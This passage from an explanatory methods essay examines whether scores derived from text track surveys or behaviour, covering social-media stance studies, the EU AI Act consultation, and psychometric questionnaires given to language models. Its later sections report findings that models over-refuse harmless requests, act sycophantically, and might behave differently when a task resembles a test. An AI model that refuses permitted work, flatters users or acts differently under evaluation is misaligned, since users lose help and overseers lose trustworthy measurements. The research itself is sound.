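Many people never write about the subject a researcher wants to study. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) obtained 15,160 Twitter usernames from people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only about half of these accounts had ever tweeted, and 1,338 had tweeted about vaccines.

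Joseph and colleagues then read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people and judged each author's position on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or vaccines. They almost never identified the people who had given neutral survey answers, although 44 per cent of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37 per cent on lockdowns. Reading the tweets more accurately might not have helped, because many people seem to have tweeted only after making up their minds, often months after the survey.

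Changes of mind do not explain all the disagreement. Two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, even when the time between them was similar. With neutral answers excluded, about 30 per cent of the people who seemed to support vaccines or masks on Twitter had opposed them in a survey. That figure would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, because the researchers had picked similar numbers of supporters and opponents.

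The people who post most can also be unrepresentative. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) found from national election surveys that Americans with the largest difference in warmth towards the two parties post most often about politics. Comparing Democrats' and Republicans' posts will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference between the parties' ordinary supporters.

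A change in who posts can also look like a change in opinion. Törnberg weighted Twitter users by how often they posted about politics and estimated a Democratic lead of about 45 percentage points in 2020 and a small Republican lead in 2024. Users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. A researcher who scored a random sample of political posts from each year would find a large move to the right, even if nobody had changed their views. Giving each author equal weight would reduce this problem, but it would still leave out people who have stopped posting.

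### The AI Act consultation

In 2020 the European Commission invited the public to comment on its plans for regulating AI, which later became the EU's AI Act. People and organisations could rate a list of concerns in a survey and also write comments. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares what they wrote with how they answered the survey.

Of the 857 submissions collected, 348 had both text and survey ratings for safety, fundamental rights and the explainability of AI's actions. A Qwen3.5 model scored every text five times on each topic, from 0 to 5. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.994. But the scores' correlations with the survey ratings were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

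With 348 respondents, the 95 per cent interval for safety runs from about −0.08 to 0.13, so even the upper end is low. The scores also did not distinguish the three concerns. The rights score correlated 0.16 with the survey rating for explainability, almost as much as with the rating for rights, so it may mostly measure how much a respondent wrote about problems with AI in general.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then combined the three text scores into one standardised average, did the same for the survey ratings, and subtracted the survey average from the text average. A positive difference means that a respondent's concern, relative to other respondents, is higher in the text than in the survey.

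| Group | Respondents | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 38 | +1.00 | 0.68 to 1.33 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 65 | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Academics | 48 | −0.20 | −0.52 to 0.11 |
| EU citizens | 26 | −0.22 | −0.78 to 0.34 |
| Public authorities | 15 | −0.70 | −1.32 to −0.07 |
| Trade unions | 8 | −0.79 | −1.72 to 0.15 |

Gaps of this size could create a group difference or hide one. The difference between two groups' text scores equals the difference between their survey ratings plus the difference between their gaps. For business associations and public authorities, the gaps differ by 1.70. If both groups had given identical ratings, the associations would have seemed much more concerned in their texts. If the authorities' ratings had been 1.70 higher than the associations', the text scores would have been equal. If they had been 0.70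 higher, the associations would have scored 1.00 higher in the texts, even though the authorities had reported more concern in the survey.

### Did business associations exaggerate their concern?

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that associations write for several audiences at once, including regulators, customers and investors. Emphasising the dangers of AI may make the associations look responsible, while public authorities may not want to seem alarmist. Both researchers accept that they cannot tell from their data whether any of this was deliberate. There are also reasons to doubt that the associations exaggerated at all.

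The gap is relative, so a positive gap does not show that an association expressed more concern in its texts than in its ratings. An association with an average text score and an unusually low survey rating would have a positive gap even if it had exaggerated nothing.

The survey wasn't private either. The Commission told respondents in the questionnaire that it would publish their responses, though they could choose to withhold their names. The digital rights group EDRi published its own ratings in *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and gave partnership with the private sector the lowest possible score. A lobby group's ratings are part of its lobbying, so the contrast between a public text and a private survey answer, which is central to the audience explanation, is weaker than it sounds.

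Associations also had a reason to write about risk while asking for lighter rules, because the Commission had proposed strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 55 per cent of business respondents wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk uses, and businesses often complained that the definition of high risk was unclear. They also warned against regulatory burdens and against ignoring the benefits of AI.

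In its completed form, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), AmCham EU, an association that represents American companies, was asked for any other concerns about AI. It answered that liability rules should be "risk-based" and regulation proportionate. A model rating discussion of risk might give such an answer a fairly high score, although AmCham EU's main concern there is regulation.

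### Mentioning a concern and having it

The model's instruction also differed from the survey question. For safety, the model had to judge "Does the text talk about safety risks, accidents, or reliability of AI systems?" and give a 0 if the text did not mention the subject. Survey respondents instead rated how important a concern it was that "AI may endanger safety", from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Someone can consider safety very important but write only about privacy, or discuss safety at length because a regulator asked about it.

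The form's layout may have made this worse. The text box after the list of concerns asked for those "not mentioned above" and allowed only 500 characters. If the scored text included answers from this box, respondents who had just given safety the top rating had good reason not to mention it there.

Joseph and colleagues encountered a similar problem with tweets about lockdowns. Many parents complained that teaching their children at home was exhausting, but many of them supported lockdowns for the sake of public health. Their tweets expressed strong feelings about lockdowns but did not show whether the parents approved of the policy.

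Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also tried a second prompt, which told the model to predict the survey ratings. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16, and they concluded that the problem went beyond the prompt. This was not a fair test, because the new instructions still defined the scores mostly by how prominent a subject was. A 4 meant an explicit policy demand or a detailed argument, and a 5 meant that the subject dominated the submission. The model still had to give a 0 to any subject the text did not mention.

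The new prompt also described the survey scale wrongly, as running from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The form offered 1 to 5 and a separate "No opinion" option. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina describe the survey data as running from 0 to 5 too, so it is unclear what a 0 in the data means. If it stands for "No opinion", the analysis treated respondents who declined to give a rating as the least concerned.

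Prompting the model to rate strength of concern itself might work better, but probably not much better for the many texts that barely mention the subject.

### What the low correlations can show

Each survey rating is a single self-reported answer that may contain a lot of error. But this error alone could not plausibly explain the result for safety. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the text score had no random error, the reliability of the ratings would have to be as low as about 0.07 to produce an observed correlation of 0.13, the top of the interval. A lack of variation in the ratings could weaken the correlation further. In a related question about rules for high-risk AI, between 83 and 91 per cent of all respondents rated each proposed requirement as important or very important. If the ratings of concerns were similarly high, they varied too little for any text score to correlate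 strongly with them.

The correlations also pool all types of respondent, which could hide a relation within each type. Suppose two equally large groups are 0.85 within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, but one group scores higher in the texts and the other scores higher in the survey. If the correlation within each group were 0.2, the overall correlation would be about 0.02. Business associations and public authorities might differ in this way. Calculating the correlation separately for each type would help, but 15 public authorities and 8 trade unions are too few for useful estimates.

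The study is therefore strong evidence that these text scores cannot substitute for the survey ratings. It is much less evidence of how concerned the respondents really were, because neither measure is a record of what they did. For companies, such a record might be their later spending on independent safety tests.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the scores may still be useful as a measure of public expression. A researcher who wants to know which dangers regulators read most about doesn't need the scores to match the survey. But that use would need different evidence, such as agreement with human ratings of how prominent safety is in each submission.

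### Text written for the researcher

Found text, such as forum posts, is what people write for their own purposes. Elicited text is what they write because a researcher asked them to, and LLM scores based on it can agree much more closely with self-reports. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, baseball fans rated a day at the stadium from 0 to 10, then explained their rating. GPT-4.1's predictions from these explanations correlated 0.82 with the ratings. The typical explanation was about 350 characters, so a short text can be enough if it answers the right question.

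Even then, the predictions were about one point too low on average. Some fans gave their day a 10 and then wrote about long queues and expensive parking. A rating summarises the whole day, but people tend to write about whatever stood out. If fans at two stadiums were equally happy but one stadium had terrible parking, the text scores could differ even though the ratings did not.

Bagdon and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained one model on the text of social media posts and another on descriptions of the same events that the posters wrote for the study. The average F1 rose from 0.50 with the posts to 0.60 with the descriptions, and for joy it rose from 0.58 to 0.74. The researchers had removed the name of the target emotion from the descriptions, so the improvement did not come from posters naming it. The descriptions probably helped because they included facts that the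 posters' friends on social media already knew.

Elicited text doesn't always need to be about the construct. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026), an Auburn University dissertation, used transcripts of 133 people answering a chatbot's questions about their vocational interests. Established predictive models and large language models scored the transcripts for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence, and Li compared the scores with self-reports. For personality and intellect, the scores were about as valid as scores from questions written for those traits, and sometimes more valid. The predictive models did not match that validity for emotional intelligence, but the language models inferred it better.

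This seems to conflict with the consultation study, where the subject of the text mattered a great deal. One explanation is that an extravert may sound like one when discussing almost anything, including careers, while a view on AI safety shows only if the writer brings it up. Risk tolerance probably falls in between. The chatbot's users also had less reason than a lobby group to persuade anyone. With 133 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.14 to 0.45, so two sets of questions could look equally good and still differ noticeably. The chatbot study compared the scores with self-reports, so it does not show whether the scores would predict behaviour.

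### Choosing the text and the prompt

For the forums, the researcher should first decide whether the score is meant to describe posts or people. Found text is the right choice for studying how day traders talk to one another, but "boldness of posts" would be a better name for that score than "risk tolerance". To measure the members' own risk tolerance, the researcher would do better to ask people in both forums the same question, such as how they last decided where to put a large sum of money and what they would have done if it had lost a third of its value. Both groups would then be writing about the same topic for the same audience. However, this costs more, the people who agree to answer may be unusual, and their answers may read more like questionnaire responses than everyday writing.

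Asking privately also matters, because a job applicant answering a recruiter's chatbot is writing elicited text but has as much reason to make a good impression as someone posting in public. The forum researcher can measure the effect of the audience by telling a random half of the authors that their answers will appear on their forum and the rest that only the researchers will read them. If day traders score 1 point higher on average when told their answers will be public, and pension savers score 0.7 lower, the audience could account for 1.7 points of a 2-point gap between the forums' public answers. The researchers are still an audience for the private answers, but they are the same audience for both forums.

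The amount of text per person should be similar in both groups, particularly if the score depends on whether an author mentions something. If each paragraph has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning safety, a three-paragraph comment has a 27 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once, and a 20-paragraph position paper has an 88 per cent chance. An organisation with staff to write long papers would seem more concerned about safety than a citizen with the same opinion. Several texts from different weeks are also better than one long text, because a single text may reflect an unusually good or bad day.

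The prompt should separate how strongly an author holds an attitude from whether the text mentions the topic. For example, a pension saver might write, "Everyone here keeps talking about risk, so I've moved the lot into government bonds." The saver mentions risk but seems to have little appetite for it. As in Pita's grain calibration, the researcher could first ask whether the text gives any evidence of the author's own willingness to accept losses, and only then ask how strong that willingness is.

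The model also needs a "cannot tell" option. Giving a 0 to every author who never mentions risk mixes cautious people with people who were writing about something else, such as tax forms. Leaving those authors out can also skew the comparison, because the remaining ones chose to write about risk and may differ from the rest. The researcher should report what share of authors in each forum had no usable evidence. If that is 10 per cent of day traders and 60 per cent of pension savers, the comparison of average scores covers only 40 per cent of the pension savers.

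## Testing scores taken from the text of AI systems

A bank that plans to let a language model manage customers' investments might first ask the model how much risk it tends to take. The score then describes the model that wrote the text instead of a human author. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) argues that such a score needs more evidence than one from a model used only to score other people's text. A model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have either.

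The bank could leave that question open if the model's answers predicted its trades. But in most studies that compare models' answers with their behavior, the answers predict little of that behavior, even when they are very consistent and differ clearly between models.

### Personas that change the answers but not the replies

Researchers can create known groups by giving a model personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight personas to seven models, which then filled in a 40-item questionnaire about values. They compared how the personas changed the answers with real differences between the same groups in a European survey. The average cosine similarity across ten values was 0.60, where 1 means the changes followed the same pattern as the human differences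 and 0 means they were unrelated. It reached 0.95 for young adults and 0.86 for left-wing people, so the questionnaire would easily pass a known-groups test on age and politics.

When the models responded to everyday requests instead, the average similarity was −0.03, with −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. Men's and women's values differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so the opposite signs suggest that both personas moved the replies in roughly the same direction.

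Song and colleagues used 104 real requests, each with five prepared replies that the models had not written. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. These data linked many replies to particular values and traits. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability the model assigned to the replies linked to that value.

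Song and colleagues tested eight models without personas, from four families released in 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. For each model, they ranked the ten values from strongest to weakest. On average, the rankings from a long and a short questionnaire correlated at 0.74, but those from the long questionnaire and the replies correlated at only 0.31. For the Big Five traits, the figures were 0.77 and 0.26. With only five traits to rank, the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90.

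Adding up log-probabilities gives longer replies lower scores, so a value could look weak just because its replies were long. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average per token (a word or part of one), and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. A more important limit is that they compared values within a model, so their result does not show whether the questionnaire can identify which of two models is more cautious or more benevolent.

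### Questions that reveal what they measure

A questionnaire statement such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" makes its purpose obvious. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a particular value or trait, the average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaire items and 0.09 for the everyday requests and replies. A model that recognises the trait can answer every item about it the same way, however it behaves elsewhere.

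They tested this explanation by rewriting the items. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in scores between items on the original Big Five questionnaire, but only 24 per cent on the rewritten one. The fall on the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53 to 43 per cent, and not statistically significant.

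Training may strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, the share of variation explained rose from 42 to 61 per cent on the original values items but stayed at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones.

Because models can recognise questionnaire items, some earlier evidence for questionnaires is also weaker. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) argued that some models gave valid personality scores, but its outside criteria were other questionnaires. For example, it compared extraversion with a mood questionnaire and agreeableness with an aggression questionnaire. A model that has learned which traits go together could produce the expected correlations even if its scores had no link to its behaviour.

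Language models' answers to a questionnaire do not always have the same structure as people's answers. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the personality items did not group into the traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

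### A questionnaire written for language models

Human trait words may be the wrong vocabulary for describing models. For example, two models might differ in how often they refuse harmless requests, which no personality questionnaire covers. Contreras (2026) tested this objection in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about typical model behaviour.

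Contreras began with 12 tendencies already documented in language models, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing too much and adding unrequested detail. The test had 20 statements to agree or disagree with and 5 multiple-choice scenarios for each tendency. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five factors.

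To see what the models did, Contreras sent each one the same 20 everyday requests five times and collected 2,500 responses. The requests let the models be bold or cautious, for example, without asking them to be. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five factors. Three language models also rated the responses, but none rated a model from its own developer.

| Factor | What a high score means | Answers and human ratings | Answers and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
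|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
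| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The questionnaire was highly reliable. Factor scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least 0.965 with those from the other 15. But its average correlation with human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this low correlation, because a perfect questionnaire could still have correlated between 0.55 and 0.78 with them.

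Guardedness provides the clearest evidence. People's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed well with the ratings from language models, so the rated models did differ in how cautious they seemed. The questionnaire did not detect these differences. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it almost two standard deviations below the average for guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it a little below average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

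Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for unreliable measurement, although the interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. But the answers hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and may relate more to whether a response seems to contain unrequested extras.

The study largely removes the objection about human trait words. A statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" describes visible model behavior that people can judge. If answers to such statements don't predict the ratings, the vocabulary of human personality is not the cause.

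The format of the questions may have affected the scores. The statements and the multiple-choice scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's agreement with a statement about refusing requests did not predict which option it would choose in a scenario about refusing one. Contreras suggests that survey prompts may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each factor, and a different set might have brought out larger differences between the models.

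### Sexism, racism and moral advice

A test's scores can also correlate with those of other tests as expected and still fail to match behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores for sexism and racism correlated 0.47 across models, much as theory predicts for people. Valuing authority correlated 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and valuing fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism.

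Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in three everyday tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for otherwise identical men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to American cities. For morality, they gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. The correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Models with lower racism scores tended to favour white users more in their neighbourhood recommendations.

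Model size may explain part of the result for racism. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models in a family tended to have lower racism scores but more biased recommendations. Larger models may recognise offensive statements better and also have learned more about which neighbourhoods have mostly Black or white residents. If so, the negative correlation reflects differences in size more than any tendency for a model to hide its racism.

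Pronouns can distort the measure of sexist language. Jung and colleagues counted words that earlier researchers had linked to stereotypes about men and women. The list of "communal" words, stereotypically associated with women, contains "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man would often use "his", so it will score as more communal even if the two letters are otherwise identical. The size of this error depends on how often a model uses pronouns, so it could change the ranking of the models. The neighbourhood task avoids this problem because it uses income, rent, unemployment and similar figures for each area.

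The tests were also sensitive to presentation, and a score that changes with presentation cannot predict behaviour well. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B kept the same answer on only 28 per cent of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19 per cent of the sexism items. In a similar case described by Lin, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences GPT models had shown.

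### Asking about a specific act

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that self-reports can predict behaviour. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found that the traits models reported matched their behaviour about as often as expected by chance for small and medium models, and only modestly more often for some of the largest. The 2026 paper points out that broad traits predict particular acts only weakly in people too. It compared Big Five traits with questions about a specific intention, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

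Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and a second task tested sycophancy, meaning whether the model gives in to other people's opinions. The honesty task tested whether the model's stated confidence was well calibrated, and the implicit bias task had the model sort words into categories. In some runs the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others they were in separate ones. The table shows the main correlation for each task.

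| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the most predictive Big Five traits correlated only 0.06 to 0.07 with the first three tasks, so matching the question to the act helped.

However, these are correlations within each model. Kocielnik and colleagues ran every model under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposite policies the questions described. The correlations therefore show whether a model's behaviour changed when its answers did, not whether the model with the most cautious answers plays most cautiously. This also makes the comparison with people less impressive, because the human correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour comes from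 differences between people.

For sycophancy, the answers seem to predict behaviour in the same conversation because the questions themselves influence that behaviour. Asking a model to evaluate a policy made it more likely to follow that policy while the questions were still in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions to another conversation, the answers stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two versions, but the sycophantic behaviour did not (−0.02). A bank would face the second situation, because the model would not normally have the bank's questionnaire in its context while trading.

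The honesty result is more encouraging because most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. Across all tasks, however, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their answers more stable between conversations but did not restore the correlation with behaviour for any model.

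The negative correlation for implicit bias (−0.66) is harder to count as a success. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected it, reasoning that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also report that explicit and implicit attitudes usually correlate weakly and positively in people. If the negative correlation is stable, it could still help predict what a model will do, as long as nobody takes the model's answers at face value.

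### Word associations and the mood of stories

An indirect measure might avoid the problem of obvious questions. In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model whether each of 5,000 common nouns and verbs made it think more of "comedy" or "tragedy". The model's pessimism score was the share of words that it linked to tragedy in both of two runs.

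Ma and colleagues report a correlation above 0.85 between these scores and the mood of stories that the models wrote. They gave each model five of the words and asked it to write a story using them. The mix ranged from five comedy words to five tragedy words, and each model wrote 600 stories. Another language model, Qwen2-72B, rated how negative each story was, and its ratings rose with the number of tragedy words supplied.

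The correlation is therefore between the words the researchers chose and the resulting stories, within each model, so it doesn't show that a model with a higher pessimism score writes darker stories. The list excludes adjectives to avoid openly emotional words, but it includes "bullying", and almost any writer would produce a darker story from "bullying" than from "party". A simple control would be to predict one model's stories from another model's associations. If that worked nearly as well, the measure would mostly reflect the meaning of the words.

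A better test would give every model the same words. Llama 3.1 70B had a pessimism score of 0.31 in English and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.13, so Llama's stories should be darker. Ma and colleagues come closer to this test when they compare languages. They report that differences in mood between the models' English and Chinese stories were in line with the models' scores in each language. GPT-4o, for example, had similar scores in the two languages and wrote about equally negative stories in both. This is promising, although the English and Chinese stories started from different word lists.

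The measure adapts the Implicit Association Test, which uses people's reaction times to detect attitudes they may not report. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which adapted a different version of the test, notes that language models have no real reaction times. It treats its scores as explicit associations between words, not hidden attitudes. The same caution seems right for comedy and tragedy.

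### Does generated text count as behaviour?

Writing is most of what a chatbot does, whereas a day trader's posts are separate from the trades. If a model writes a biased reference letter, the letter is the act that harms the applicant. Generated text can therefore be a fair record of behaviour when it is the product users receive and the prompt does not ask the model to describe itself. Text about an act the model could perform, such as "I would sell the shares", is only a statement about behaviour.

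Advice meets this criterion. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one request, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five minutes and the user has not checked their savings. All ten human participants preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

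All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in scenarios where people disagreed about the right choice, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two results are not directly comparable, because the midpoint of a rating scale does not correspond to choosing the impulsive action in half of the scenarios, and how often a model chooses it depends on how the researchers wrote them. The self-reports also often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others, which is better evidence against them.

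Even that failure may have occurred because models give nearly the same advice, which leaves little difference between them for any score to predict. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared advice from ten models of different families, the models agreed at least 83 per cent of the time on average, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly.

### Tool calls as a record of behaviour

When a model acts through other software, a log of its tool calls is closer to the forum authors' account records. If the bank's model trades in a simulated account, the log will contain its buy and sell orders, and the fixed formula used for the forum authors can calculate the share of volatile assets from them.

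*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which appears to be the first benchmark for the values of AI agents, pairs each task with a working software environment. It compared four models, including GPT-5.4, on the same items presented as multiple-choice questions and as tasks for an agent. The same model could have a strikingly different profile of values in the two formats, which suggests that a bank should be wary of using a model's answers to predict its actions as an agent. But four models are far too few to show whether the answers can predict which agents will differ from others.

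*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that use websites. Telling an agent which values or preferences to follow changed its decisions, as a known-groups test would require, but the agents were still very sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. A log of their clicks therefore partly reflects the website's design, as a log of human activity on social media partly reflects the platform's design.

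If the bank tells one model to protect customers' savings and another to maximise returns, their orders will also differ, largely because of the instructions rather than the models. A fair comparison gives each model the same instructions, tools and market data, and repeats the task under several sets of instructions. The simulation should also look realistic, since a model might trade differently if the task resembles a test.

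### Language models as judges

Free text has no equivalent of a list of orders, so researchers often have another language model judge it. This works best when the judge has little to decide. In the advice study, the judge only had to match each response to one of two written actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. GPT-4o did a similar task with the moral advice that Jung and colleagues collected, and matched the human label 88 per cent of the time.

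Using a language model to judge an abstract quality is riskier. Contreras found that models' questionnaire answers about responsiveness correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings of their responses but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. Developers train most models to be helpful assistants, so the same standard for a good response may shape both the questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the agreement.

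The evidence for this shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for having tested other factors. There is stronger evidence of a simpler bias, since the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with the number of words in a response, while people's ratings correlated 0.44. As with averaging over models, adding judges would not remove a bias that they all share. Checking a sample of their ratings against human ratings would at least reveal it.

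### Few models, and many of them related

Researchers can recruit hundreds of people for a study, but only a few dozen important language models are available at any time. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation must be at least about 0.60 across 11 models, 0.50 across 16, and 0.40 across 25. Contreras estimates that confirming the correlation of 0.40 for verbosity would take about 50 models. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so the results do not rule out a moderately useful questionnaire for that factor.

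Asking more questions doesn't solve this. Contreras collected 258,097 answers, which made each model's score very precise, but there were still only 25 models to compare.

Many of those models are also related. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may be similar both in their answers and in their behaviour. Suppose each family contains $m$ models, and that models in the same family correlate $\rho_x$ on the questionnaire and $\rho_y$ on the behaviour. For testing whether the two are related at all, $N$ models are then worth roughly

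$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

unrelated ones. With 16 models in four families of four, and a correlation of 0.7 within families on both measures, the effective number is only six or seven.

Model families can also create a correlation in the same way as the two forums. If one developer trains all its models to describe themselves as cautious and to refuse many requests, the answers will correlate with refusals across developers, but they may not predict which of that developer's models refuses most. Contreras checked for such effects by leaving out each developer in turn. No conclusion changed, although the verbosity factor looked quite different without OpenAI's four models.

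Researchers can get a larger sample by treating different settings of one model as if they were different people. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature, prompt and persona, and Peereboom and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at different temperatures. The sample can then be as large as the budget allows, but it only shows how scores vary across settings, which doesn't help a bank that needs to choose between two models.

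The bank can also test the model's trades directly. Questionnaires are attractive for studying people because months of account records are hard to obtain, but a model can complete a simulated year of trading many times in an afternoon. Testing the trades may therefore be cheaper than finding out whether a questionnaire predicts them.

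## Deciding what a strong, weak or missing correlation supports

Suppose the forum researcher compares 150 day traders' risk scores with their account records and finds a correlation of only 0.05. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction badly.

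For the forums, the language model may have scored trading slang instead of risk tolerance. Or risk-tolerant people may not hold more volatile assets, perhaps because they take their risks in property or their own businesses. Or the accounts may hold too little of the authors' savings to show how much risk the authors take.

### Finding out which explanation is right

The most useful next step is probably to test an established measure against the same accounts. If a risk questionnaire correlates 0.30 with the day traders' holdings, the accounts evidently can reflect risk tolerance, and the score is the likely problem. If the questionnaire correlates no more strongly than the score, the problem is more likely to be the theory or the accounts, although both measures could also be poor.

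In that case, the researcher could also look at a second behaviour, such as how much optional insurance the authors buy. If high scorers buy less insurance but do not hold more volatile assets, the score probably reflects something about risk. The researcher could then repeat the original comparison among authors who keep most of their savings in the account, which would help show whether the prediction was wrong or the accounts were a poor test of it.

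A researcher can check whether noise hid the relation by calculating the correlation twice for the same authors, first with four weeks of records and then with a full year. A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 would suggest that four weeks were too few. Comparing authors with long records to authors with short ones would give a less clear answer, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

A researcher who tests a useless score in 20 separate subgroups has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one correlation that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require fresh data after any change to the scoring or the theory. A researcher who decides that the score works only for traders under 40 needs a new sample of traders under 40. Cronbach and Meehl also say that a negative result from a proper study of a published test should be a "stop sign" for people who want to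 use it, even if its developer still hopes to rescue it.

### Why a non-significant correlation does not show that there is no relation

With 150 day traders, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from −0.11 to 0.21. The result is not significant, but the true correlation could be 0.2, which is about as high as many questionnaires achieve. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread errors in science.

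An equivalence test can provide evidence that a correlation is too weak to matter. The researcher first chooses $\rho_B$, the smallest correlation that would matter. The usual method then tests two hypotheses, that the true correlation is at least $\rho_B$ and that it is at most $-\rho_B$. If the researcher can reject both at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the true correlation lies between $-\rho_B$ and $\rho_B$.

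This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely inside the bounds. The interval is

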